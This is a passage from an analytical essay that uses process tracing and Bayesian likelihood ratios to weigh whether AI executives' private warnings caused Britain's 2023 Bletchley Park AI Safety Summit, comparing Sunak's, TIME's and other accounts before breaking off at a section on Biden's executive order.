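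The same clue can belong to different tests, depending on what the researcher assumes. Holmes's client might regard the odd knife found with Straker as damning or as merely unusual. In the British case, two weeks passed between the Downing Street meeting and the announcement of the summit. An analyst who believes governments need months to prepare such an announcement will conclude that planning began before the meeting, while one who believes prime ministers announce first and plan later will suspect that the meeting prompted it. Both need to learn more about how Downing Street worked that spring before they can use the dates as evidence.

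### Odds and likelihood ratios

Fairfield and Charman think researchers can do without the four named tests, because evidence always supports an explanation to some degree and the boundaries between the tests are artificial. They use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how much new evidence should change a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For two explanations, H1 and H2, and a piece of evidence, E, the full version is:

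P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

The prior odds are how probable the analyst thinks H1 is compared with H2 before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. P(E | H1) is the probability of the evidence if H1 is true. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under H1 than under H2. To estimate it, the analyst imagines a world where H1 is true and judges how surprising the evidence would be there, then does the same for H2.

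This comparison can change how one reads a government's stated reasons. In *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, Fairfield and Charman (2025) compare the theory that governments hold back on climate policy when other countries do with the theory that the balance of power at home decides it. John Howard's government in Australia declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, citing America's absence from it. The first theory predicts this, but a pro-business government that wanted an excuse might well have said the same, so Fairfield and Charman give the evidence only weak to moderate weight. Labor then won the 2007 election and ratified the treaty although the United States was still outside it, and Fairfield and Charman regard this as strong evidence for the second theory. A minister's speech in 2023 that cited Altman's fears resembles Howard's stated reason, because a government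 that wanted a policy for other reasons would also have been glad to quote him.

In an invented example, an analyst named Ann compares two hypotheses. H1 is that the executives' warnings led Sunak to hold the summit. H2 is that officials had already settled on a summit and used the warnings to justify it. Ann starts with odds of 1 to 3 for H1, or a 25% chance if these are the only two possibilities. She then finds a briefing note, dated the day after the Downing Street meeting, that recommends a summit and cites the warnings. She puts the chance of finding such a note at 30% if H1 is true and 5% if H2 is true, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying her starting odds by 6 gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that H1 is true.

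Her colleague Ben starts from the same odds and accepts the 30%. But he thinks officials who had already chosen a summit would eagerly quote famous executives to support it, so he puts the chance of the note under H2 at 20%. His ratio is 1.5, and his posterior odds are 1 to 2, or 33%. Ben therefore thinks the warnings probably didn't cause the summit, while Ann thinks they probably did. The table also shows the results for other starting odds.

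| Chance of H1 before the note | After the note, with Ann's ratio of 6 | After the note, with Ben's ratio of 1.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 40% | 14% |
| 25% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% |

Ann and Ben agree about what the note contains and when an official wrote it, but they disagree about how often officials quote outsiders to support decisions they have already made. Ann and Ben could investigate that by reading other notes from the same office.

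If Ann had searched equally hard and found no note, the ratio would have been 70% to 95%, or about 0.74, and her estimate would have fallen only from 25% to 20%. The note is a smoking-gun test because finding it raises her estimate much more than not finding it lowers it.

Suppose Ann next reads a memoir in which an adviser recalls that the executives changed the prime minister's mind. She thinks this is twice as likely under H1 as under H2, which would raise her confidence in H1 from 67% to 80%. But if the adviser reread the note before writing the memoir, Ann would expect the two to match under either explanation, so the memoir would add almost no evidence. Fairfield and Charman therefore insist that analysts judge each new piece of evidence given what they have already counted. They say this can be extremely difficult, because pieces of evidence can depend on one another in several ways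 at once.

Fairfield and Charman prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit used for loudness, by taking ten times the logarithm of the ratio to base 10. Pieces of evidence can then be combined by adding their decibels instead of multiplying their ratios. Ann's ratio of 6 is about 8 decibels and Ben's 1.5 is about 2. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. A single note falls far short of that, even on Ann's reading. So does one of Bennett's illustrations of a smoking gun, in which the evidence has a probability of 20% if the explanation is true and 5% if it is false. That ratio of 4, or 6 decibels, would raise the probability of an explanation from 40% to only 73%.

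### Are the ratios just opinions?

An obvious objection is that Ann and Ben made up their numbers. A physicist can often work out the probability of a reading from a theory and a description of the instrument, but nobody has a comparable theory of when British officials write notes. Fairfield and Charman concede this and warn that numbers can hide vagueness behind "false precision". The method also takes a lot of work. Their full analysis of six pieces of evidence about one Chilean tax reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases.

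*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks, 2020) criticises the method more broadly, arguing that its advocates give researchers too little practical guidance and too few warnings about its pitfalls. One danger is that a small, consistent bias in the analyst's judgement can produce great confidence from thin evidence. If the analyst gives five independent clues a likelihood ratio of 2 each, the explanation's probability rises from 50% to 97%, although no single clue is strong. If the true ratios were 1.2, it would rise only to 71%.

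Bennett, Fairfield and Charman defended the method's use in qualitative research in *Understanding Bayesianism*. The defenders' best reply to the charge of subjectivity is that anyone who draws a conclusion from mixed evidence is already weighing it, and numbers let others see how. Fairfield and Charman point out that two scholars may both say that a document "moderately" favours an explanation when one means 8 decibels and the other 18, a tenfold difference in the likelihood ratio. They recommend reporting a range where a number is hard to choose, and checking how much the conclusion changes when the doubtful numbers change. They also let readers supply their own prior odds.

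This reply justifies using the formula to locate a disagreement, as in the case of Ann and Ben, but not putting much trust in the final percentage. An analyst who reports a 73% probability that the warnings caused one of the 2023 policies is mostly reporting a personal judgement, though a conclusion that holds for every reasonable choice of ratio deserves more confidence.

### Officials as witnesses

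Much of the public evidence about these decisions is testimony, such as Sunak's account of the summit's origin and the account of Biden's order by Bruce Reed, then the White House deputy chief of staff. Fairfield and Charman treat the fact that a person made a statement as the evidence, and the statement's truth as part of what the researcher is trying to find out. The researcher can compare how likely the person would be to make the statement if it were true with how likely they would be to make it if it were false.

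In one of their examples, a president's adviser says that a legislature passed a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. The adviser has every reason to say this whether the appeal worked or the president's staff bribed the legislators, so the statement may be weak evidence, however well informed the adviser is.

Officials can misremember events even when they don't mean to mislead. Dür notes that people forget, read later knowledge back into the past and connect unrelated events into a story. An official who has since come to worry about extinction may remember it as the main subject of a meeting that was mostly about jobs and fraud. People also remember vivid moments better than gradual causes, so officials are likely to remember the executives' visit to Downing Street better than months of drafting by civil servants.

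Witnesses also have reputations to protect. Lobby groups tend to claim influence and decision-makers tend to deny it, so a prime minister may prefer to remember the summit as his own idea. An executive may take credit for regulation when speaking to employees who worry about safety, but deny responsibility for it to investors who worry about rules. Speakers also flatter their listeners, so the same official might praise Amodei's foresight at an Anthropic event and Hinton's at a university.

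Later employment can bias an account in either direction. A former official who works for an AI company, or hopes to, has a reason to describe its chief executive as far-sighted, but may also play down the company's past influence so that the job doesn't look like a reward. Readers can't check for either bias when a source is anonymous. They also may not know whether the source was present when the decision was made, or whether anonymous quotations in two newspapers came from the same person.

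Four rules help in deciding how much weight a statement deserves:

- Prefer accounts from soon after the event. An adviser who spoke in June 2023 had less time to forget, and did not yet know which policies would become famous.
- Give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. A minister who admits that the idea came from a company is more believable on that point than a company that takes the credit. The relevant interest is the one the speaker had at the time of speaking, which may differ from the one they had in office.
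- Look for details that someone else could check, such as a date, a list of those present or the option that ministers rejected. "The meeting was a turning point" offers nothing to check, and a fluent storyteller can invent colour, so detail only helps if it could turn out to be wrong.
- Find out whether accounts that agree are independent. Two colleagues who discussed the decision for years, or who read the same newspaper story, may amount to one witness.

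Suppose an official told a historian in June 2023, in an interview sealed for ten years, that her department had proposed a summit in March and ministers had refused until they met the executives. Suppose a former minister told an AI company's conference in 2026 that the company's chief executive had "opened our eyes". Both statements support the same claim, but a reasonable analyst might give the official's a likelihood ratio of 10 and the minister's barely above 1.

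Fairfield and Charman applied similar reasoning to the 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. They tested the explanation that the president had shamed the right-wing opposition into accepting the reform during an election campaign about inequality. The former president and a finance official both told this story, which flattered their own side. Fairfield and Charman counted the two statements as one piece of evidence because the accounts were probably not independent. They still gave it a ratio of 10 because they trusted the informants' knowledge and sincerity. A reader who trusted the informants less would choose a lower ratio.

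Informants also told Fairfield and Charman that the government had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before but dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. They judged this evidence 1,000 times more likely under their own explanation than under one that credited Chile's consensual institutions, since those institutions had not changed. They judged it only about twice as likely under their explanation as under one in which the rich had less to lose by 2005.

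Earlier refusals would be just as informative about the AI policies. If ministers had repeatedly rejected a summit before hearing the warnings, it would be hard to credit the eventual summit to civil servants who had been recommending one all along. But ChatGPT was also new, so the refusals would do little to separate its effect from that of the warnings.

### Reputation and results as measures of influence

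Political scientists who study lobbying have two standard ways of measuring influence besides process tracing, and Dür compares all three as used in research on the EU. He explains that influence is hard to measure because groups can lobby officials directly, campaign in public, affect who gets into office or make governments afraid of losing investment. Groups also work against one another and may do their most important work before a proposal exists.

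Researchers measure attributed influence by asking the groups themselves, their peers or outside experts who was influential. This is comparatively simple, and respondents can take every channel of influence into account, including private ones. But the answers measure reputation. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain about the other's influence. Experts may repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. Altman would probably score highly in a survey about the policies of 2023 because he is the best-known person in the story, whether or not he changed any official's mind.

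Preference attainment is a comparison between what a group wanted and what it got. One study that Dür describes covered 15 legislative proposals by the European Commission and measured how far national governments moved towards each group. If G is the group's preferred position, M0 the ministry's first position and M1 the final national position, then:

influence = |G − M0| − |G − M1|

Suppose regulation of frontier models is rated from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict). The executives want 8, and the government moves from 3 to 6. The gap between them shrinks from 5 to 2, so the executives' score is 3. But any academics who also wanted 8 get the same score, and both groups get it even if the government moved only because ministers had tried ChatGPT. If opponents would otherwise have moved the government to 1, and the executives kept it at 3, the executives' score is 0 even though they succeeded.

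Assessments of lobbying success also depend on the choice of baseline. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) finds that they differ according to whether researchers account for the "reversion point", the outcome that would apply if no new agreement were reached. It also finds that different ways of including this point give largely similar results.

The method works better for lobbying over the text of a law than for warnings. The Statement on AI Risk proposed no policy, so it contains no request to compare with the outcome. Altman did propose licensing, but Biden's order did not include it. He would therefore score low on that issue, even if his testimony was why the White House acted at all.

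Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence, because researchers rarely find evidence for every step of the process, and he expects preference attainment to overestimate it. Process tracing also lacks a standard for judging how much influence a group had. In one case he discusses, an oil companies' forum helped to prevent a European fund for pollution damage, as it wanted, yet the researcher concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions.

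Another of his examples is a study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, and the Single European Act of the 1980s. The researcher's evidence was the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing of its activities. All three kinds of evidence are easy to find for 2023. The executives met Harris and Sunak, the governments' policies mention catastrophic risks, and those policies came soon after the warnings. But much the same evidence would exist if ChatGPT had alarmed executives and officials separately.

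Dür recommends combining methods so that their biases partly offset each other, although he acknowledges that researchers may not know what to do when the results conflict. For the AI policies, researchers could use a survey to help them choose whom to investigate and a comparison of texts to find the passages that need explaining, but they would still have to trace how those passages got into the policies.

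*Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED, explains that process tracing can show how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate the size of the net effect. A perfect set of minutes might prove that the executives persuaded Sunak in May, but it could not by itself show how likely he was to have held a summit that year without them.

### The records that would settle most

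Internal briefing notes would help most in determining whether the warnings caused a policy. They show what advisers recommended, which alternatives they considered and what reasons they gave to colleagues they did not need to impress. Notes from before the first warnings matter as much as those from after. If officials were already recommending a summit in January 2023, Ann would have to lower her estimate sharply, even if later notes quoted Altman approvingly.

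Dated drafts are the best evidence of whether the warnings affected a policy's content. A researcher who had every draft of Biden's executive order could find the week in which the duty to report on large models first appeared, then check whom the drafters had met and what papers they had received before then. A change made after a company sent written comments on the text would suggest lobbying. There would be stronger evidence that the warnings mattered if the change instead followed a private briefing about biological weapons in which the company proposed no wording.

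Diaries and calendars help establish the order of events. A calendar can show that a meeting happened, but rarely what anyone concluded from it. A diary can show both, and the diarist writes without knowing how events will turn out, although politicians often keep diaries with publication in mind.

Embargoed interviews, recorded early and published later, can fill gaps in the documents. Recording early reduces forgetting, and delaying publication reduces officials' temptation to please a present or future employer. The interviewer should speak to junior drafters and opponents of the policy as well as the former ministers who are easiest to reach. It also helps to start with an open question about where the idea came from, before anyone mentions Altman, Hassabis or Amodei.

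Most of these papers will stay closed for some time. Britain normally transfers government records to its National Archives after 20 years, so the files on Bletchley are due there in about 2043. The public can request Biden's presidential records from January 2030, five years after he left office, though some categories may stay closed longer.

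## The Bletchley Park summit

British officials' papers about the summit will stay closed for years, so the most direct evidence of why it took place is Rishi Sunak's account. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked him what had inspired the summit. Sunak replied that there was "a particular moment that led to the summit", when Altman, Hassabis and Amodei came to see him together at Downing Street.

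As Sunak remembers it, the three told him that their technology had begun to surprise even them by how fast it was improving, and that it would bring new risks he would have to deal with while in office. He thought about this overnight and told his team the next day, "We need to do something about this." He wanted world leaders to meet specifically about AI, outside the G7 and G20, and he wanted the companies in the room because private firms, unlike the governments that built nuclear weapons, had developed this technology. Some officials were nervous about arranging a global summit on a new subject in six months. Sunak said he would champion it himself, and he soon had the support of Biden and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

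### The case for the executives

If Sunak remembers correctly, the argument that the executives caused the summit has five steps:

1. The three executives warned Sunak in private about serious risks from AI.
2. He had not yet decided to hold a summit.
3. Their warning made him decide to hold one.
4. Nothing else at the time would have led him to the same decision.
5. His decision was enough to make the summit happen.

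There is little reason to doubt that the conversation took place or that Sunak had the power to act on it. The joint statement of 24 May 2023 confirms that he and the executives discussed "existential threats", and he announced the summit on 7 June. The dispute is about whether he had already made up his mind, whether the executives changed it, and whether he would have held a summit without them.

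### Sunak as a witness

Sunak told this story three years after the meeting, while visiting Microsoft for its summit of chief executives. He was then an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic, as Smith mentioned in the interview. In the story, Amodei is willing to bring bad news about his own product, and Sunak listens and acts, so it reflects well on both men and nothing in it goes against Sunak's interests.

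His later jobs can't fully explain his account, though, because he had said similar things in 2023. In Washington that June, he told Sky News that "the creators themselves have talked about risks" comparable to nuclear war and pandemics, The Independent reported. He said this was why he had been bringing the companies together. In a speech on 26 October, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers" were giving warnings.

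These remarks, like John Howard's stated reason for staying out of the Kyoto Protocol, are weak evidence of what motivated the speaker. The speaker also cited the warnings only as a reason to take the risks seriously, which is a weaker claim than the 2026 story that a single conversation led to the summit.

Sunak misremembered at least one detail. He told Smith that he thought the three had otherwise appeared together only at a congressional hearing. But Altman was the only one of them who testified at the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023. Amodei testified before the same subcommittee in July, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Sunak may have been thinking of the White House meeting of 4 May, but Hassabis did not attend that either. Sunak did say that he was speaking from memory, and he could be wrong about who attended a hearing in another country but right about why he called the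 summit.

His dates are also imprecise. He said he told officials in "early '23" that they had six months, but the meeting was in late May. Six months roughly fits a decision on 25 May, which would have left a little over five months before the summit opened on 1 November. A decision in January or February would have left nine or ten.

### TIME's account of the meeting

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account of the conversation. The executives and Sunak first politely discussed how AI could help the British economy. Sunak then surprised them by saying he wanted to discuss the risks, and asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TIME attributes this account to two people with knowledge of the meeting. It also reports that Sunak invited the three executives to a summit Britain planned to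 host in November, and that each agreed to let the government examine new models before release.

This version contradicts Sunak's on two points. In it, the executives had not come to warn Sunak, who raised the danger himself, and the summit was already being prepared.

TIME's version also has a problem with dates. The declaration must be the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The centre gathered signatures before publication, so the three may have signed by 24 May, and someone, perhaps an adviser with friends at the companies, may have shown Sunak the text early. Otherwise, TIME's sources may have combined the meeting with a later conversation.

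The claim about existing plans is weaker than it looks. TIME names no source for the sentence about the invitation, and the writer may have mentioned November only to tell readers which summit he meant. On 8 June, Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), a Reuters report, noted that the government had given no date beyond "later this year". The government named the place and the days only later, in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. If officials had been planning the event for months, they would probably have had a date and a venue to announce in June. The lack of both is some evidence that the decision was recent, and it doesn't depend on Sunak's memory.

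A third version gives the executives more credit than Sunak does. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, write that the three heads discussed existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. They cite a 2024 Politico article. If this is right, the executives suggested the summit as well as warning about the risk. Sunak says the summit was his own idea.

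| Account | Who raised the risks | Where the summit came from |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, 2026 | The executives | Sunak thought of it overnight |
| TIME, 2025 | Sunak | Britain was already planning it |
| Ritchie and colleagues, 2025 | Not specified | The executives argued that Britain could lead one |
| Joint statement, 24 May 2023 | Not specified | No mention of a summit |

Of these four accounts, only the joint statement dates from the day itself. In it, the UK Government described AI safety as increasingly "an international endeavour" and Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion". Sunak's government was therefore already claiming a leading role abroad on the day the executives spoke to him. Overnight, he may have decided only what form that role would take.

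The absence of any mention of a summit is weak evidence for Sunak's version, because governments often save good news for a better occasion. Sunak announced this summit the day before he met Biden in Washington. If the chance of no mention were, say, 95% without a plan and 60% with one, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6, too small to settle whether a plan existed.

If TIME's version is right, the meeting was not the origin of the summit, but the executives' warnings could still have been. According to TIME's sources, Sunak was worried because the heads of the companies had signed a declaration about catastrophe, so their warning would have reached him before the meeting.

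### What Sunak had heard before the meeting

Sunak had heard from AI executives before 24 May. *The silent coup* (Dunn 2026), a New Statesman report based on dozens of interviews with mostly unnamed people, describes several private briefings. Henry de Zoete, who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, arrived in Downing Street in 2022. He told Simon Case, then Britain's most senior civil servant, that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had recently admitted at the White House that they could not fully explain how their own models behaved or say how dangerous the models might be. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

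Dunn reports that Altman met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing fake recording of the prime minister's voice. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat.

Not all of these conversations were executive warnings about catastrophic harm. A politician who heard a faked voice would grasp at once how AI could help with fraud or disinformation, but would learn little about the risk of extinction. The briefing that de Zoete arranged was closer to a warning about catastrophic harm, since people who admit that they don't understand their own product are also admitting that they can't promise to control it.

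Scientists and officials also gave warnings. Dunn reports that shortly after ChatGPT's launch, Geoffrey Hinton told Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, that superintelligence carried huge risks. Hinton's most pressing worry was persuasion. According to someone who was there, he pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do. Hinton was probably still working for Google then, but he did not run it, so his warning was a scientist's rather than an executive's.

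In April 2023 Sir Jeremy Fleming, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, spoke to the Cabinet about the risks of AI. The Jersey Evening Post reported that Sunak closed the discussion by telling ministers that AI policy could be among their most important work of the next few years. Downing Street said the risks Fleming covered included disinformation. When reporters asked about an existential threat to humanity, Sunak's spokesman said the government was "well aware of the potential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking.

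Civil servants had also warned ministers of an existential threat from AI. In LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023), published eleven days before the Downing Street meeting, Stuart Russell complained that ministers still favoured light-touch regulation despite these warnings.

So the executives can't have introduced Sunak to the subject on 24 May, though they may have turned a worry he already had into a decision. The earlier briefings make it more plausible that executives influenced him over several months, but they also show that he heard the same message from others.

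Russell's complaint helps in comparing these sources. By the middle of May, Sunak's government had heard from Hinton, the intelligence services and its own civil servants, but it did not announce a summit until three weeks later. If warnings from scientists and officials had been enough, the government would probably have responded earlier. But the private briefings from executives had not produced a summit by then either. The circumstances changed in the second half of May, when the three came together, the G7 had just met and the Statement on AI Risk was about to appear.

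### The taskforce that came first

Part of Britain's response was clearly under way before the meeting. In March 2023 the government launched an AI taskforce in an update of its defence and foreign policy, modelling it on the taskforce that had bought and organised Britain's Covid vaccines. In April it gave the AI taskforce £100 million. Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups who later became Sunak's representative for the summit, helped design the taskforce that spring, according to a profile in TIME.

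The original purpose was mostly economic. Ritchie and colleagues quote the government's aim of securing "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models, and of spreading their use. In the announcement, the government also spoke of safe and reliable models and of making Britain a standard-bearer for AI safety. In a white paper that March, it had called it premature to regulate foundation models specifically.

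Safety became the taskforce's main job in June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had signed the pause letter and written an essay for the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. The government later renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute.

The May meeting with the executives did not cause the taskforce's creation, because the taskforce already existed. The shift from growth to safety came after the meeting, and the executives' warnings may have contributed to it. Hogarth's appointment explains the change in the taskforce's work equally well, although Sunak may have chosen him because the executives had made safety seem urgent.

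The three companies also influenced policy by giving the taskforce access to their models, which they could have done without warning of catastrophe. In a speech on 12 June, Sunak announced that they had promised "early or priority access" for research and safety. TIME reports that nobody in Downing Street yet knew exactly what that meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused. The two sides settled on tests through a chat interface, and agreed that the companies would not log what the testers typed.

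### What Clifford told MPs

Clifford gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, six days after the summit ended. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), is the fullest official explanation from that time of why Britain held it. He said that Sunak had decided to hold the summit "in the summer", when there were already powerful systems "whose capabilities surprised their creators" and much stronger ones were due in 2024. OpenAI was rumoured to have spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and Clifford expected the next models to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. Neither the government nor the developers could tell in advance what those models would be able to do.

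Clifford credits the technology rather than the people who talked about it, but his account is compatible with Sunak's. A prime minister can't see for himself that a system has surprised its makers. Someone has to tell him, and Sunak says this was one of the two messages the executives brought to Downing Street. Clifford gave MPs the same message two and a half years before Sunak's interview, so Sunak did not invent it to please Anthropic. But the companies had said similar things in public, and Clifford may have been repeating what he had heard from them himself.

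Clifford did not mention the Downing Street meeting in this answer. That is only weak evidence against Sunak's version, because the committee's chair had asked him to define safety, not to say who had persuaded the prime minister. His "in the summer" is also a poor guide to when the decision was made, because he had joined the science department for the summit long after the announcement, about ten weeks before he gave evidence.

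Clifford is not independent of the executives either. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), published by The Citizens, a campaign group critical of the summit, notes that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017. TIME's profile describes him as on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI firms. If Clifford and Amodei gave Sunak the same message, it would not count as two separate assessments of the danger.

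Clifford, a government adviser, also repeated the content of the executives' warnings on television in the week Sunak announced the summit. On 5 June, two days before the announcement, The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within two years* (2023) reported his warning that people could already use AI to design biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. He also described what he took the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk to fear, the creation of "an intelligence that is greater than humans".

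### Other reasons to hold a summit

Critics at the time thought that advisers and campaigners had led Sunak to AI safety. In September 2023 Politico linked his interest to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophe. Byline Times (2023) asked what was motivating British strategy, and whether public money was being spent for private benefit. Such reporting can show who knew whom and who paid for what, but to show that these people caused the summit, it would also have to identify a decision that one of them changed.

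It is hard to treat the advisers as a rival cause to the executives, because the advisers often worked through the executives. If de Zoete had not arranged the briefing from OpenAI and Anthropic, the government might never have received it. If so, he helped the warnings reach Downing Street, and the warnings still helped cause what happened next. The advisers would be a rival cause only if they had persuaded Sunak with their own arguments. Hogarth may have done so through his essay, but he had no official post when Sunak announced the summit.

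Campaigners' influence on the announcement is clearer. Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reprinted the government's text, which refers to a warning from "dozens of leading experts" the week before. This can only be the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety organised. The government called the signatories experts, a word that describes Hinton and Bengio at least as well as Altman. In October, ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) also connected Sunak's June announcement with the letter from "hundreds of scientists and tech executives".

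Sunak also wanted a role for Britain, and said in his June speech that he wanted the country to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain had left the European Union, so it had no say over the EU's AI Act, and it had no company that could match the American ones, since DeepMind belonged to Google. Dunn argues that Sunak "had no choice" but to make Britain a convener of discussions. In 2018, before Sunak's government, a House of Lords committee had proposed that Britain bring countries together over the ethics of AI, with a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The summit also benefited Sunak at home, and the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged that he would be happy with how the public story had turned out.

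Britain's ambition to lead on AI explains why it would want to host a summit, but it explains less well why the summit came in 2023 and was about safety. Successive governments had held that ambition since at least 2018 without calling a summit, and the Lords committee had thought that superintelligence was a distraction from more mundane risks. A summit on growth, ethics or trade would also have served the ambition. In Mackie's terms, it was probably one of the other conditions that the warnings needed to lead to a summit, since a prime minister with no wish to stand out abroad could have responded to the same warnings by asking for a report.

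The G7 summit is the rival explanation that best fits the timing. The leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May, and three days later the joint statement cited their agreement that AI safety needed international work. Sunak had therefore just discussed AI with the other G7 leaders when he met the executives. Those discussions may well have made him think of an international answer to whatever the executives told him.

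But the G7 had its own process for AI, and a leader satisfied with it would not have needed another forum. Sunak told Smith that he wanted something different from the G7, with companies at the table. He also invited China, which does not belong to the G7. When the UK Government (2023) set out the summit's aims in September, it promised to build on the work of the G7, the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The G7's Hiroshima meeting helps to explain why Sunak wanted an international approach, but not why he wanted a separate event.

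### The four tests

The claim that executives' warnings caused the summit passes its hoop test, which requires that Sunak heard a warning before he decided to hold it. He did in every version of events. Even if planning had begun by 24 May, as TIME reports, he had already received the briefings that Dunn dates to early 2023, and nobody has produced a document that places the decision before those briefings. The narrower claim that the 24 May meeting prompted the decision passes on Sunak's account but fails on TIME's.

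Three facts are weak evidence that the executives' warnings helped cause the summit. Sunak cited the developers' warnings repeatedly in 2023, he announced the summit two weeks after meeting three of them, and Clifford gave MPs a reason for it that matches what Sunak says they told him. Together, these facts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Sunak and Clifford worked together on the summit and would have explained it in similar terms.

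Sunak's 2026 story is the nearest thing to conclusive evidence that the meeting prompted his decision. It would be conclusive if an official had written it down on 25 May 2023, but it deserves much less weight because Sunak told it three years later, while advising Anthropic. One might guess that he would be 60% likely to tell this story if the meeting prompted his decision and 25% likely to tell it if he had already decided, a likelihood ratio of 2.4. Starting from even odds, his testimony raises the chance that the meeting prompted the decision to 71%. If TIME's report is 1.5 times as likely under the rival explanation, the chance falls to 62%.

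Those figures are guesses, and small changes to them affect the result. A reader who thinks Sunak would have been almost as ready to tell such a pleasing story anyway might give his story a ratio of only 1.5. TIME's report would then exactly offset it, leaving the chance at 50%. No public evidence is a doubly decisive test.

The main rival explanation within government is that civil servants had been preparing a summit for months and used the warnings to justify it. This fits the evidence less well, because the June announcement gave no date or venue, and Sunak recalls that officials were nervous about holding a summit so quickly. Only the second point depends on his memory. It is much harder to rule out that Sunak's own ambition came first and that he used the warnings to serve it.

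### Whether, when and what

The executives' private warnings were probably among the causes of the decision to hold the summit. Sunak's account, Dunn's report of earlier briefings and Clifford's evidence all support this, and even in TIME's version Sunak was worried about something the executives had signed. It is much less certain that the warnings were necessary. Hinton, GCHQ and civil servants had given the government similar warnings, and Britain had for years wanted to convene other countries. The executives may have been the first to prompt a decision that these other influences could have produced without them.

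The evidence that the warnings affected the summit's timing is better. Clifford told MPs that Britain had held the summit when it did because much more powerful models were coming in 2024. Outsiders could guess this from the amount being invested, but the heads of the companies knew their own plans. According to Sunak, they told him that the risks would arrive while he was in office, and he then gave officials six months. Neither the Lords' old proposal nor Britain's position after Brexit set a deadline. The G7 meeting and the Statement on AI Risk may have hurried him too, so the executives can't be credited with the whole effect.

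The executives' influence on the summit's content is easiest to see in the attention to frontier models and the presence of the companies. Sunak says he wanted the companies there because they, not governments, were developing the technology. On the second day, nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford described this as a continuation of work begun over the summer, when the three leading companies had already agreed to give the taskforce access. The agreement therefore grew partly out of the executives' earlier promises to Sunak, as well as their warnings.

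British officials supplied much of the rest. By October the government had its own assessments of the dangers, including one from the intelligence agencies. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said he was taking the highly unusual step of publishing them. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he wanted other governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm" at the summit. The taskforce's researchers opened each roundtable at Bletchley with their own findings. One demonstration, unrelated to extinction, showed a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

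Clifford also listed bias, electoral interference and misinformation among the subjects on the agenda, and told MPs that countries still disagreed about how broadly to define safety. The term "frontier AI" also had backers outside the companies. Ritchie and colleagues trace it to a debate among policy researchers in 2023 about regulating only the most capable models. Altman had asked the Senate for licensing, but Britain did not introduce it. In the week before the summit, Sunak said the country would "not rush to regulate".

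The evidence that executives influenced ministers is stronger for their private conversations than for their public statements. Sunak and Dunn describe meetings, and nobody in these accounts says Altman's Senate testimony changed anyone's mind in Downing Street. If Sunak decided on 25 May, the Statement on AI Risk came out five days too late to influence the decision, though in time for officials to quote it when they announced the summit. If he instead asked the executives about the statement on 24 May, as TIME's sources say, it had worried him before it was published.

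## Biden's executive order

Rishi Sunak traced the Bletchley summit to a conversation with three chief executives. American officials explaining Biden's executive order have mostly cited ChatGPT, cloned voices and Washington's failure to regulate social media. When they mention the heads of AI companies, it is usually as people the government had to push.

### What officials said

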